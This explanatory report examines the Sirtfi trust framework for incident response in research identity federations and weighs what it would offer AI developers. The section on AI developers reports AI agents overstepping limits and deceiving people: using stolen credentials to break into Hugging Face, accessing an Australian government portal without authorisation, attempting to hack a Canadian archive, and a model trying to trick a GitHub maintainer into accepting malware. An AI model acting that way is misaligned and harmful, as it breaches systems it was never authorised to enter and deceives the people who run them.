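# Trust frameworks and information sharing for AI incident response across organisations

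## Why incidents cross organisations and what a trust framework does

A trust framework is a set of published rules that lets organisations with no common authority rely on each other for a stated purpose. Here the purpose is incident response, which means containing, investigating and repairing a security incident while it is still under way. Most organisations have some procedure for incidents on their own systems. That procedure is not enough when the attacker moves on to another organisation's systems, because the staff who found the intrusion can't control those systems and often don't know the people who run them.

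Universities and research laboratories met this problem early because they routinely let each other's users log in. They responded with Sirtfi, the best-documented framework of this kind. The current version, *A Security Incident Response Trust Framework for Federated Identity (Sirtfi)* (2022), starts from the fact that one login may open services at many organisations, so an attacker can use a break-in at one to attack the others. A victim then has to work out whom to contact elsewhere, if anyone, and why the two sides should trust each other. AI developers faced a similar problem in 2026, when AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on computers with little supervision) got into other organisations' machines.

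### One stolen login

In an invented example, a physicist works at Northfield University, which belongs to an identity federation, a group of organisations that accept each other's user logins. She uses three services outside the university: a computing cluster at a national laboratory, a data archive abroad, and a wiki for a telescope project. None of them holds a password for her. When she opens one, it sends her browser to Northfield's login page. Northfield checks her password and confirms her identity to the service, which then lets her in. Northfield is the identity provider, and the cluster, archive and wiki are service providers.

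On Monday someone tricks her into typing her password into a fake page, and by Tuesday the thief has been inside all three services. On Wednesday an administrator at the cluster notices her account running software that has nothing to do with physics, and blocks the account there. This protects only the cluster, and only Northfield can suspend the login itself. The administrator also cannot see that the thief has visited the archive and the wiki. Northfield's login records would show the access to all three services, but nobody at Northfield has a reason to check them yet.

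So the administrator has to contact Northfield. The login shows which university vouched for the user, but not who handles break-ins there, and a message to the helpdesk may sit in a queue for days. Even if the message reaches the right person, that person sees a stranger asking for a named employee's records, which is also what a fraudster would ask for.

With Sirtfi in place, the administrator looks up Northfield in the federation metadata, the shared machine-readable register of members. Northfield's entry lists the name and e-mail address of a security contact and is marked to show that Northfield claims to meet Sirtfi's requirements. The administrator e-mails the contact. Northfield suspends the login, finds from its records that the thief used it at the archive and the wiki, and warns their security contacts. They need the warning even after the suspension because the thief may still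 have sessions open at both services, which Northfield cannot close.

To get the mark, Northfield's staff compare their practice with Sirtfi's list and declare that they meet every item. This is a self-attestation, an organisation's own statement with no outside check. The registrar, the federation operator that enters members' data in the metadata, confirms only that Northfield has made the claim and supplied a contact, and publishes both. The mark therefore gives the cluster's administrator only Northfield's promise to answer and some reason to think its staff have read the list.

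### Where Sirtfi came from

Sirtfi grew out of an older document by security officers in research computing. *A Trust Framework for Security Collaboration among Infrastructures* (Kelsey, Chadwick and colleagues, 2013) presented the work of the Security for Collaborating Infrastructures (SCI) group, whose members came from several large computing networks. One of these was the Worldwide LHC Computing Grid, a collaboration of more than 170 computing centres in 36 countries that serves the experiments at CERN, the particle-physics laboratory near Geneva.

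The Grid used machines from several other networks, which had similar policies but in many cases could not agree on a common text. Standards such as ISO 27000 gave good guidance for an organisation under a single management, but not much for a collection of separately managed ones. The SCI group therefore agreed on the subjects that a security policy must address and left the content to each network. It deliberately kept many requirements vague. For instance, the networks differed on time limits for installing security patches, and in the group's experience it worked better to let each set its own.

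Two features of the SCI document probably look more interesting now than when it was written. Kelsey and colleagues recommended that each network grade itself from 0 to 3 on every requirement, with the top grade requiring review by an independent external body. They also required, in a footnote, that a person be responsible for everything a software agent does. They presumably had in mind programs that submit computing jobs. Sirtfi did not keep the scale or the footnote.

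The move from computing networks to federated logins began in April 2014. Kelsey (2015), in *Trust and Security for FIM (Sirtfi/SCI)*, a talk at CERN, traced it to an intense discussion among research communities that wanted to use these logins for production services. He and Romain Wartel, a security officer at CERN, took on adapting the SCI text. Kelsey's talk reproduced a slide of Wartel's from May 2014, titled "Wild West", about eduGAIN, the service that links national federations. Its participants had no minimum requirements to meet, no duty to help in an incident, no channel for reporting one, and no assurance that they would hear about a compromised identity provider. Federation metadata had places for administrative, billing and helpdesk contacts but did not suggest a security contact, according to *Sirtfi is now ready for adoption!*, a notice from GÉANT, the European research-networking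 body.

The group that wrote Sirtfi first met on 18 June 2014. By Kelsey's account, its members wanted a lightweight framework that dealt only with incident response, in which identity providers would assert their own compliance and a flag in the metadata would show it. The group had to cut its drafts to get there. In October, *A Security Incident Response Trust Framework for Federated Identity (Sirtfi)* (Kelsey, 2014) still included SCI's sections on legal issues and personal data, and suggested writing to a generic "abuse" address if there was no proper security contact. By February 2015 the group was split over whether Sirtfi should require members to tell others about a compromised account. Those against the requirement held that procedures developed elsewhere would cover the matter.

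Barton, Basney and colleagues (2015) published version 1.0 of Sirtfi on 14 December 2015 without a duty to notify. They left the procedures for coordinating a response to be "defined elsewhere". In November 2016 REFEDS, the international forum of research and education federations, issued the *Sirtfi Identity Assurance Certification Description* (2016), which set out how to record compliance. Version 2, published on 28 July 2022, merged the two documents and added the duty to notify, more than seven years after the argument about it.

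Version 2 also gives the aims more clearly than its predecessor:

- organisations can communicate and coordinate when an incident runs through a federation;
- investigators have a reasonable collection of event data to work from;
- the systems that directly handle federated logins have at least minimal protection.

All this has to work without a central authority that assigns roles. In the Northfield case, the registrar keeps the register but nobody directs the response, and Northfield acts because it promised to. According to Version 2, such promises are believable because research institutions have a long tradition of international collaboration and already trust each other through their federations' policies. This argument depends on the character of one community and may not apply to companies that compete with each other.

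### Why AI developers meet the same problem

AI developers share online services and outside evaluators, although they have no identity federation. They host models and datasets on the same platforms, chiefly Hugging Face, and their software uses code from the same public package services. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire may receive access to OpenAI's model checkpoints (saved copies of a model), source code and monitoring systems. METR and Apollo Research have also tested other developers' models. As with the physicist's password, one stolen evaluator account could let an attacker into several organisations, depending on how each developer has set up access.

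Credentials are also a shared weakness. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that OpenAI's models used stolen credentials when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

The power to act is also divided among organisations, as it was among Northfield and the three services, and none can do the others' part. *AI Security Priorities*, a research agenda from July 2026, sorts the possible measures by role. A company that runs an AI application may have to disable it or cut off a compromised integration, while the model's provider may have to revoke access, freeze fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) or return to an earlier checkpoint. The target of an attack may need help even to detect it and find out who was behind it.

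Research federations have had no real equivalent of AI agents, though. In the Northfield case, the intruder is an outsider who abuses a member's login. With AI agents, the intruder may be a member's own product, so the developer is the source of the incident and very likely has the best records of it. One incident in the Associated Press's *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) involved at least four parties. The UK AI Security Institute was testing Anthropic's model Mythos 5 on a simulated network when the model tried to trick a real software maintainer on GitHub, the code-hosting platform, into letting malware into a repository. It is far from clear which of these parties should warn which, and what contact address they should use.

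In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to files on an Australian government portal for health statistics. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency*, OpenAI identified the breach in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, by e-mail to a public mailbox. A published security contact would have given OpenAI a better address for the report, but it would not have shortened the weeks between identifying the breach and reporting it.

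Responding is harder when the victim cannot tell whose agent was involved. The Associated Press timeline includes attempts by agents in May and June to hack the website of Library and Archives Canada. Transluce reported the attempts to the Canadian government in September and said it could not confidently link them to OpenAI, although they resembled activity it had attributed to OpenAI's agents. In a research federation, a login identifies the university that vouched for it, but an agent's traffic may not identify anyone. A register of contacts is of little use to a victim who doesn't know which entry to look up. This seems to be the largest gap between the two settings, and a framework modelled on Sirtfi would not close it without a way to trace agents to their operators.

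### Sharing, reporting and responding

Discussions of AI incidents tend to conflate information sharing, incident reporting and incident response, which need different rules. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose member companies are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, distinguished the three in its brief of 12 May 2026, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*. The table summarises the brief's comparison.

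| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| When | Continuously | After an incident, within a set period | In real time, once someone has identified the incident |
| Direction | Among all participants | One way, usually from industry to an authority | Depends on the case |
| Purpose | Learning and prevention | Awareness and oversight | Containment and repair |
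| Who takes part | Industry, researchers, government | Regulators and oversight bodies | Internal teams and affected parties |

Northfield might do all three within a month. Its warning to the archive and the wiki is incident response. If the law requires it to tell a data-protection authority about the theft, that notice is incident reporting. Some weeks later, its security officer may share information by describing the fake login page to colleagues at other universities so that they recognise the next one.

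The distinction matters in practice because sharing depends on trust. The Forum warned that companies will limit what they tell their peers if taking part in a sharing forum can expose them to a duty to report. It also cautioned against assuming that a duty to report creates any ability to respond. For example, a ministry may receive a good report but have nobody who can act on it.

Sirtfi deals almost entirely with incident response. The agreement that the Forum's companies signed in March 2025 instead covers sharing safety-relevant information about flaws, threats and dangerous capabilities. The Forum described response as work that the affected developer's own teams mostly lead, with help from outside lawyers, forensic consultants and security contractors, and from government agencies in serious cases. It did not list other developers or hosting platforms, although Sirtfi is entirely about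 help between peers.

### What others have proposed for AI

No published proposal appears to use Sirtfi as a model for AI developers, so the comparison here is this report's own. Several writers do want a common arrangement. *The Crowd in the Machine* (2026), a study of that year's agent incidents, treats them partly as a failure of coordination among the responsible organisations. It reasonably argues that one company's own framework cannot replace a standard adopted by everyone an incident affects. But its model is the response to large cyber-attacks on states, which has a designated coordinating authority, and Sirtfi has none. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) addresses the related question of when a government should take an incident beyond national handling. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) calls for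 coordinated reporting and joint response, so that one organisation's discovery promptly improves safeguards on other platforms.

The nearest counterpart is the draft Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE. Staff from Nvidia, Hugging Face, CrowdStrike and other firms in the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition formed in July 2026, helped write it. The Linux Foundation opened it for comment on 4 August in *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026). SAFE would collect confidential reports of incidents and near misses, analyse them and notify the organisations affected. The Linux Foundation cites NASA's confidential reporting system for aviation as the precedent.

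On paper, both SAFE and Sirtfi provide for warning other members about a problem. A SAFE member would report to a common body, which would pass on the warning, whereas a Sirtfi member that finds the problem writes to the other members itself. The two also differ on admission. Sirtfi would take an applicant's word, but the SAFE draft states that "trust is not a security control". Mark Weatherford, Nvidia's head of cybersecurity policy, said in Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026) that the Linux Foundation was vetting a queue of hundreds of companies for the alliance. As of October 2026, the alliance's members did not include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta.

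## How members are admitted

The Sirtfi mark applies to individual systems, not whole organisations. Each identity provider and service has its own entry in the federation metadata, called an entity, and the mark covers only that entity. Northfield's identity provider has the mark, but if Northfield also ran a data archive that outsiders could log in to, the archive would need its own declaration.

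### Sirtfi's procedure

Under the rules in *A Security Incident Response Trust Framework for Federated Identity (Sirtfi)*, Northfield's identity provider got the mark in five steps:

1. Northfield's security staff assessed the system against Sirtfi's sixteen assertions. They judged for themselves how thoroughly to apply each one, because the framework leaves that to the organisation.
2. Northfield declared that it met all sixteen. Fifteen would not have been enough.
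3. It supplied a security contact with a name and an e-mail address. The name could be that of a team, and the contact could work for another organisation.
4. The registrar checked that Northfield had made the claim and that the contact was in the metadata.
5. The registrar added the Sirtfi attribute to the entry. This is a fixed web address that other members' software recognises.

Organisations can adopt Sirtfi without an audit. REFEDS acknowledges in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that Sirtfi "sets a low bar" for operational security, and it expects most organisations to comply quickly and easily. It explains that Sirtfi mainly serves to build the relationships responders need, rather than to improve anyone's defences.

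Registrars add their own formalities. According to the UK federation's *Sirtfi* page, the request must come from a person with a recognised role, such as the entity's administrative contact, and an organisation with several entities must make a separate request for each. The support team reviews the request, but the federation warns that its staff "do not verify Sirtfi compliance". In Canada, CANARIE's *Security Incident Response Trust Framework for Federated Identity (Sirtfi)* requires applicants to run the latest version of their identity-provider software, with no known vulnerabilities, whereas Sirtfi itself requires only timely patching.

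A registrar may also add the attribute without a request from the entity if it knows that the organisation is already bound by a policy that covers all the assertions. REFEDS gives the example of a federation that routes every login through a central hub and declares compliance on behalf of its members.

Once the attribute is in the metadata, other members can see it and act on it. The public list in eduGAIN's *Membership news from last 18 months* shows "SIRTFI: asserted" beside entities that have it. A service can turn away users whose identity provider lacks the attribute, and CANARIE notes that some organisations let their users log in only to services that have it.

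Such a filter must specify a version. Version 2 has its own attribute, and an entity that carries it must also carry the version 1 attribute. A filter on version 1 therefore admits members with either version, including those who never promised to notify others of an incident, so selecting only members who made that promise requires a filter on version 2.

### Keeping and losing the mark

Registrars do not have to renew attestations, because an entity that has complied once is expected to keep complying. The attribute must be removed if the entity can no longer comply or withdraws its security contact.

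The weakness is that nobody is responsible for checking whether members still comply. A member whose only security officer leaves may not think about the mark, and the registrar will not ask. That leaves others to complain. If a security contact fails to answer promptly, REFEDS suggests asking the federation operator to step in, partly so that the operator learns that one of its members may not be complying.

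InCommon, the United States federation, has a more formal route. Its *Community Dispute Resolution Process* (2018) lets any party with a stake in an entity's trustworthiness raise a concern about that entity. In the worst case, a community board recommends removing the entity from the metadata, and InCommon's steering committee must approve the removal.

The rule that an entity with the Sirtfi attribute must have a security contact does not seem to hold everywhere, even though a computer could enforce it. In figures from eduGAIN (2025), Morocco's federation has two entities with the attribute but none with a security contact, and another federation, RIF, has four with the attribute but only two with contacts. The numbers are tiny, and a formatting error in the metadata might explain them, but a registrar that made both required checks should not produce this result.

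### Who joins when joining is optional

Organisations volunteer mainly to gain access to research infrastructures. The UK federation tells its members that Sirtfi has become essential for using some of these, and names CERN, LIGO (the gravitational-wave observatory) and CILogon (a login service for research projects). A university that employs particle physicists therefore has a clear interest in complying.

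This pressure has reached only about a third of the entities in eduGAIN. GÉANT's *Report on Trust and Identity Services, Enabling Communities and Incubator* (Kremers, Sidorova et al., 2026) gives the number that had adopted Sirtfi at the end of 2025 as 1,418 identity providers and 2,026 services, or 3,444 of 10,108 entities. A table of targets in the same report gives a slightly higher count, 3,577 of 10,126.

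Federations vary very widely around the average. The table uses eduGAIN's figures from October 2025, which cover only the entities that each federation shares internationally.

| Federation | Entities | With a security contact | With Sirtfi |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of eduGAIN | 10,048 | 44.0% | 33.8% |
| InCommon (United States) | 2,433 | 100% | 99.7% |
| UK federation | 1,474 | 7.9% | 3.4% |
| CARSI (China) | 767 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
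| DFN-AAI (Germany) | 553 | 91.0% | 13.2% |
| SURFconext (Netherlands) | 226 | 90.7% | 89.4% |
| SAFIRE (South Africa) | 38 | 100% | 21.1% |

InCommon, which requires Sirtfi, accounts for 2,425 (71%) of the 3,393 entities with the mark. Without InCommon, the adoption rate in eduGAIN falls to about 13%.

Sirtfi adoption across eduGAIN is higher among services (52%) than among identity providers (23%), but leaving out InCommon also reverses this order, to about 7% of services and 15% of identity providers. This fits the access argument, because identity providers need the mark for their users to get into CERN, while a service rarely loses anything by lacking it. But only 33 of the UK federation's 694 identity providers have the mark, even though the UK has many physicists, so access can't be a strong motive for most institutions.

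In Germany, nine in ten entities publish a security contact but barely one in eight has Sirtfi, which suggests that the declaration deters members more than the contact does. Publishing an e-mail address is easy, but the declaration requires someone with authority to affirm sixteen statements on the organisation's behalf, and that person may reasonably want to check them first. Some institutions may instead see no benefit in the label once their contact is public.

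In the Netherlands, all 193 identity providers have the mark, but only 9 of 33 services do. The identity providers probably all have it because the federation declared compliance for them as a group.

### What happened when joining became compulsory

InCommon's *Baseline Expectations for Trust in Federation* (2020) made Sirtfi a condition of membership for every identity provider and service. The rule specifies version 1.0 because version 2 did not yet exist, so the largest group of Sirtfi members joined under a version that contains no duty to notify.

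InCommon began moving its members to the new rules in February 2021 (InCommon, *Baseline Expectations Adoption and Reporting Begins*, 2021). Along with Sirtfi, the rules introduced requirements for current encryption on every connection and, for identity providers, a published web address where services can send users when a login goes wrong. Members had until 17 December 2021 to comply (Bantz and Wu, *The Time to Meet InCommon Baseline Expectations 2 Requirements is Fast Approaching*, 2021).

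Nearly a year after that deadline, InCommon was still pursuing organisations that had not met it. InCommon's *Appendix B* (2022), the plan for dealing with them, shows some of the difficulties of enforcing a mandate. Ninety-five entities from 14 organisations met every requirement except stating that they complied with Sirtfi. Companies ran 89 of the 92 services in this group. Demco Software had 44 of them and had not answered, and e-mail to its executive contact bounced. Microsoft had three and had not answered either.

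InCommon's Community Trust and Assurance Board recommended leaving all 95 in the metadata, because removal would have interrupted services that other members were using. One supplier, BoardEffect, had registered a separate entry for each of its 19 customers, so removal would have penalised those customers for the supplier's failure to respond. InCommon instead froze the entries, so that an owner could not publish any change until it acknowledged Sirtfi. It also maintained that these organisations were already bound by Sirtfi through their terms of service.

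That position is sensible as contract law, but it leaves the declaration with little meaning. Demco was bound by the requirements, but InCommon didn't know whether anyone at the company had read them.

On 12 December 2022 InCommon removed 30 entities. Its November plan had proposed removing 33, of which 31 were entries that their owners had stopped using or were about to withdraw. The other two were services with inadequate encryption whose owners had not responded. Almost all of the 30 removed were therefore probably obsolete. The plan did not propose to expel anyone merely for failing to declare compliance with Sirtfi. Wu (2023) reported in *Baseline Expectations 2 Implementation Reaches Important Milestone* that by January 2023 more than 98% of the remaining entities met the new requirements. The federation then had over 6,200 entities, many of which it does not share through eduGAIN.

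Compulsion therefore got nearly every entity to hold the mark and name a contact, with few expulsions, though it took nearly two years of administrative effort. The high figure is also partly due to software. The slides InCommon's *Baseline Expectations* report that by early 2023 the federation's registration system enforced the required fields but did not check whether e-mail to the contacts could be delivered. Members who want to register a service will tick a required box, so the tick does not show that they follow the practice it describes.

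South Africa's procedure is slower but has stricter penalties. SAFIRE (2025) made Sirtfi compulsory for new identity providers from 1 September 2025. Existing providers had to attest compliance or explain in writing why they could not. Those that did neither would be removed from eduGAIN on 1 March 2026 and risk suspension from the national federation a month later. If SAFIRE accepts a provider's reasons, it may publish a summary of them, and the provider gets up to a year's grace but does not receive the Sirtfi mark.

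This option seems better than how InCommon treats silence, because it gives an organisation that falls short an honest alternative to ticking the box and lets other members learn what is missing. SAFIRE also requires an annual review, which Sirtfi does not, and accepts new attestations only to version 2 of Sirtfi. It tied the mandate to a campaign against outdated login software, some of it more than a decade old, arguing that software with known vulnerabilities is incompatible with the assertion about patching. In October 2025, a month after the new rules took effect, 6 of its 29 identity providers had the mark, so most still had to decide what to do.

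The Sirtfi mandate may spread to every entity in eduGAIN, whose steering group has accepted a recommendation to require it, according to Kremers and colleagues. InCommon's experience suggests that this would greatly increase adoption, except among some suppliers who do not answer e-mail.

### Admission by sponsors and auditors

Incident responders have their own organisations, which are older than Sirtfi and much harder to join. These organisations admit response teams, whereas the Sirtfi mark is given to systems without checking the teams behind them. Northfield could have both, with its security team belonging to one of these organisations and its identity provider carrying the Sirtfi mark.

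The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) is a global association, which counted 387 member teams in 83 countries (FIRST, 2017). An applicant needs two existing members as sponsors. Under FIRST's *Guidelines for the Membership Application Process*, archived in 2021, the sponsors announce the application, a member of the membership committee helps the applicant through it, and other members can comment. The process includes a site visit to the applicant. The applicant must also assess itself against SIM3, the Security Incident Management Maturity Model.

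SIM3 measures how well a team is organised, not whether it can stop a given attack. The Open CSIRT Foundation (2019), which maintains the model, defines maturity as how well a team governs, documents, performs and measures its work. The model lists several dozen items under organisation, people, tools and processes, and scores each from 0 to 4. One item is the procedure for passing a serious incident up to senior management. A team scores 0 if it has never thought about the matter, 1 if the staff know whom to phone but have not written it down, 2 if they have written it down, 3 if the head of the team has formally approved the procedure, and 4 if someone above the team also checks it regularly.

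Sirtfi did not keep the SCI document's graded scale, so a team whose procedures are unwritten and known to only one person makes the same declaration as a team with audited procedures.

Trusted Introducer, a service of the European incident-response community TF-CSIRT, uses SIM3 more strictly. It has three levels, which TF-CSIRT's *Trusted Introducer* describes:

- A listed team has the endorsement of the community. It needs two accredited or certified teams as sponsors, and then the full members vote, which takes four to five weeks according to TF-CSIRT's *Listing of Cybersecurity Teams*. Listing is free.
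- An accredited team has committed itself to a defined level of good practice and to the community's policies. Two staff members, called Introducers, oversee each application, as TF-CSIRT's *Invitation for Accreditation* explains. Accredited teams pay fees, and in return they can vote and see restricted information, according to TF-CSIRT's *Membership Opportunities*.
- A certified team has also demonstrated its maturity under SIM3 to approved auditors. TF-CSIRT has certified teams in this way since 2010.

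| | Sirtfi | FIRST | Trusted Introducer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence demanded | The organisation's own declaration and a security contact | Two sponsors, a site visit and a SIM3 self-assessment | Two sponsors for listing; a commitment to set practices for accreditation; demonstrated SIM3 maturity for certification |
| Who checks | The registrar, and only that the claim and contact exist | Sponsors and the membership committee, with comments from members | Full members, then Introducers, then SIM3 auditors |
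| Renewal | Not required, though a federation may add a review | Outside the admission process | Regular work to keep any level; after three years, a team that is still only listed must show continued support |
| Removal | Compulsory once the entity can no longer comply | Outside the admission process | Status depends on the regular work |

Sponsorship includes a site visit, after which at least two teams know the people they may have to call at night and have put their own reputations behind them. A declaration doesn't provide this. But sponsorship is slow, and it favours applicants who already know people in the field. FIRST's older guidelines advise applicants to look for sponsors at its annual conference, which suits those with a travel budget, such as a university. Sponsorship would hardly be practical for admitting thousands of login systems.

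AI developers would not have that problem of scale. A framework for the six companies in the Frontier Model Forum, their outside evaluators and the main hosting platforms might start with a few dozen members, few enough for site visits and even audits. Finding sponsors would be more awkward, because many obvious candidates would be the applicant's competitors. A competitor could withhold sponsorship for commercial reasons, or grant it too easily, hoping for the same favour later. Auditors who work for none of the members, as in SIM3 certification, would probably suit this group better.

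### Trust marks in OpenID Federation

Research federations may soon change how they record the Sirtfi claim. Their metadata currently follows SAML, an older standard for exchanging logins, and the claim is a one-line attribute in a file that the federation publishes. To withdraw the claim, the registrar edits the entry, and the change takes effect elsewhere as other members' systems fetch the new file.

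OpenID Federation, a newer standard, has separate objects called trust marks. A trust mark is a digitally signed statement that a named entity meets a named set of requirements. An issuer that the federation recognises for this purpose signs the mark, and the entity presents it with its other details. The mark can carry an expiry date, and the issuer can also run an online service where anyone can check whether a mark is still valid.

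GÉANT says it is planning a version of the Sirtfi mark for this standard. The wider move to the standard is at an early stage. eduGAIN began a pilot in July 2025, and 12 federations were participating by the end of that year, according to Kremers and colleagues.

Someone other than the registrar can issue a trust mark, so a federation could give the job to a security team that knows more about incident response. It could also have separate marks for self-attested and audited compliance, and a service with sensitive data could require the audited one.

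Expiry dates would matter more, I think wrongly overlooked in SAML, because they change what silence means.

At present an entity keeps its mark until someone removes it. If marks expired after a year, an organisation that never responded would lose its mark automatically, and InCommon would not have to follow up on bounced e-mails to find out whether anyone still vouched for the claim. The issuer could also withdraw a mark early without changing the rest of the entity's registration, but a service that never used the status lookup would keep accepting the mark until it expired.

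The standard does not specify what evidence an issuer should ask for. An issuer could sign a Sirtfi trust mark on the basis used today, which is an e-mail claiming that the organisation has assessed itself. The signature would then prove only who accepted the claim and when.

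## What the minimum requirements say and leave open

An organisation that claims the Sirtfi mark makes sixteen statements, called assertions. The table paraphrases them from version 2 of *A Security Incident Response Trust Framework for Federated Identity (Sirtfi)*. The labels stand for operational security (OS), incident response (IR), traceability (TR) and user rules (UR).

| Assertion | What the member declares |
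|---|---|
| OS1 | It installs security patches for operating systems and applications in a timely manner |
| OS2 | It has a process for managing vulnerabilities in the software it runs |
| OS3 | It uses threat intelligence (information about current attacks) to detect possible intrusions, and acts on them in a timely manner |
| OS4 | It can suspend, change or end a user's access in a timely manner |
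| OS5 | It can contact its users and the people responsible for its services |
| OS6 | It has an incident response capability with enough authority to contain an incident and repair the damage |
| IR1 | It supplies a contact for incidents to any federation it belongs to that asks for one |
| IR2 | It answers other members' requests for help with an incident in a timely manner |
| IR3 | It notifies other members' security contacts when an investigation suggests that their systems are involved |
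| IR4 | It is able and willing to work on an incident with the members affected |
| IR5 | It respects users' privacy, as its own policies or lawyers define it |
| IR6 | It respects the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels for how far information may travel, and uses it when discussing incidents with other participants |
| TR1 | It keeps relevant logs, with accurate times and identifiers for systems and users, and can use them in an incident |
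| TR2 | It keeps those logs in line with its own incident response policy or practices |
| UR1 | It has rules and conditions of use |
| UR2 | It has a process for notifying all users of them |

Four of these requirements use the word "timely", but Sirtfi sets no time limit for any of them. REFEDS explains that suitable times for OS4 depend on a service's maturity and resources, and that the response should be proportionate to the incident's impact.

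Sirtfi also lets each member organisation decide how thoroughly to meet the requirements, on the ground that only that organisation can judge its risks. It advises members to focus on the systems that handle federated logins and to spend in proportion to each risk.

### Operational security

REFEDS reads OS1 as ruling out unsupported software, because nobody issues patches for it. The support can come from a vendor, an open-source community or the organisation's own programmers. OS2 covers flaws that no patch addresses. If a login product has a known flaw and its vendor has not released a fix, Northfield has no patch to install under OS1, but under OS2 it still needs some way to deal with the problem, such as turning off the affected feature.

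Under OS4 and OS6, Northfield needs the technical means to suspend the physicist's login, and its responders need permission to use them. REFEDS does not require a member to document this capability, so one administrator who knows what to do and has the authority could be enough. If a subcontractor runs the login system, Northfield should be confident that the subcontractor will help.

OS5 does not entitle outsiders to a user's details. The cluster's administrator can ask Northfield to contact the physicist but cannot demand her telephone number. Sirtfi also does not require every account to belong to an identifiable person. REFEDS addresses that in a separate framework on identity assurance.

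### Incident response and user rules

IR2 and IR4 overlap, but REFEDS explains that IR4 is meant to require active help beyond an acknowledgement, even from a member the incident has not harmed. IR5 limits that help, because a member's own lawyers decide what privacy allows. Northfield could therefore refuse to give the cluster a name from its login records and still comply.

The incident framework includes user rules to warn users that an organisation may restrict their access after unauthorised use. The rules need not mention federated logins as long as they cover what users do through those logins.

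### Traceability

A member can satisfy TR2 with almost any log retention period, because it only has to follow its own policy or practice. A member whose policy is to delete logs after two weeks complies by doing so. Sirtfi's explanatory text refers only to keeping logs "for a period of time".

Other bodies specify how long to keep logs, and the periods differ widely. The Digital Research Alliance of Canada (2023) requires at least 90 days. The European Open Science Cloud (EOSC, 2021) requires 180 days. EGI, a federation of computing centres, requires six months for successful remote logins to its machines and three months for most other services, where local law permits. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Guidelines for system monitoring* (2025) call for at least twelve months of searchable logs.

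### What version 2 changed

The main change was IR3, the duty to notify. Under version 1, a member only had to help when another member asked, so Northfield could have discovered the thief's visits to the archive and the wiki and told neither of them without breaking any promise. IR3 requires it to write to both, even if its investigation only suggests that they are involved. But IR3 sets no deadline and doesn't even include the word "timely".

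IR3 requires members to warn the other members involved in an incident, but it does not require them to warn a central team. During the consultation on the draft, Sven Gabriel proposed adding eduGAIN's own response team to IR3, because the team would struggle to coordinate a response to incidents it had not heard about. The working group discussed this with him and agreed to deal with it in guidance (REFEDS, 2022). Because some members are outside eduGAIN and have other coordinating teams to notify, IR3 adds only that notification should also follow the procedures of the member's federations.

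Both versions have sixteen assertions, although version 2 is described as version 1 plus one. The 2015 text of *A Security Incident Response Trust Framework for Federated Identity (Sirtfi)* included a promise to follow the organisation's own incident procedures. Version 2 dropped that promise and does not list the deletion among its changes. Its new explanatory text describes the incident-response assertions as a supplement to local procedures, but a member attests only to the labelled statements. Version 1 also required a process to ensure that users accepted the rules of use, whereas UR2 in version 2 requires only that users be notified of them.

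Strictly, a member can meet version 2 of Sirtfi without meeting version 1, although REFEDS's *Coexistence of Sirtfi v1 and Sirtfi v2* (2022) says otherwise. For example, a university that e-mails its rules to users without asking them to accept them could meet version 2 but fail version 1. This matters little for security, but registrars must add the version 1 attribute to every version 2 entry, so some entries may carry a version 1 claim that nobody assessed.

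The wording of OS3 also changed. Version 1 required mechanisms to detect intrusions and protect systems from immediate threats, but did not mention threat intelligence. The working group classed the rewording as a clarification, and *Sirtfi Version 2* (Kelsey, 2024) attributes such clarifications to survey responses and other feedback. Still, a member that detects intrusions without any outside information about attacks could reasonably wonder whether it still complies.

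### How SAFIRE argued its case

SAFIRE, the South African federation, had to consider its own compliance because its members' logins pass through a central hub that it runs. It assessed the hub and related systems against version 1 and published an answer to every assertion (SAFIRE, 2017). Halse writes in *Sirtfi Compliance of SAFIRE* that this was more detail than the federation normally requires of its members, who need only send the declaration. SAFIRE asks for this on the institution's letterhead, signed by the person responsible for the assessment, and publishes a redacted copy.

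Some of the answers are strong. SAFIRE's servers installed operating-system patches automatically on release, and staff reviewed any outstanding ones every working day. The national research network's response team had tested the systems for vulnerabilities, although SAFIRE's operator is part of that network. Logs stayed on the servers for a week and on a separate logging server for 183 days.

Other answers show how little can be enough to meet the requirements. For intrusion detection, SAFIRE had "only informal mechanisms": a live display of log entries in its offices, staff who knew what normal activity looked like, and some automated tools. Its incident response capability was also informal and consisted of the federation's staff. Both would probably score 1 out of 3 on the scale that Sirtfi's designers abandoned, where 1 meant that a function works but is undocumented. For the Traffic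 Light Protocol, SAFIRE gave only a plan, writing that staff "will be sensitised" to it.

The answer to the assertion about requests for help is one sentence on giving incidents priority, followed by a warning that SAFIRE had no mandate to respond for its members. Readers learn who will act at the hub but not how soon they will act.

This candour is useful because another member could read the document and decide that a display on an office wall was not good enough for a service holding medical data. Later versions do not allow that judgement, since SAFIRE (2018) and SAFIRE (2025) contain the scope and a signed declaration but no reasons for any assertion. The 2025 declaration is to version 2, including the reworded OS3, but an outsider cannot tell whether the staff watching the screen had since acquired threat intelligence or better tools.

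### Two truthful members

An invented case shows the effect of these freedoms. Northfield University and Westbrook College run the same login software. Northfield installs patches within two days and keeps login records for a year. Westbrook's only administrator installs patches during maintenance every sixty days, and the college deletes login records after two weeks. Each has written its practice into policy, checked itself against Sirtfi, and declared in good faith that it complies.

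On 1 March the software's developers release a patch for a flaw that lets an attacker log in as any user. On 2 March an attacker logs in as one of Northfield's chemists and opens a data archive and a wiki. Northfield installs the patch the next day. The attacker turns to Westbrook on 10 March and spends eighteen days impersonating its users at various services, including the same archive.

On 14 April the archive's administrator finds altered files and traces them to one account from each university. She writes to both security contacts, who answer that day and suspend the accounts.

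Northfield finds the false login of 2 March in its records, along with the attacker's network address and the visit to the wiki. It warns the wiki's operators, as IR3 requires, and tells Westbrook about the address and the flaw. Westbrook patches its system that afternoon, sixteen days ahead of schedule. So far the framework has worked well, and the better-equipped member has helped the weaker one.

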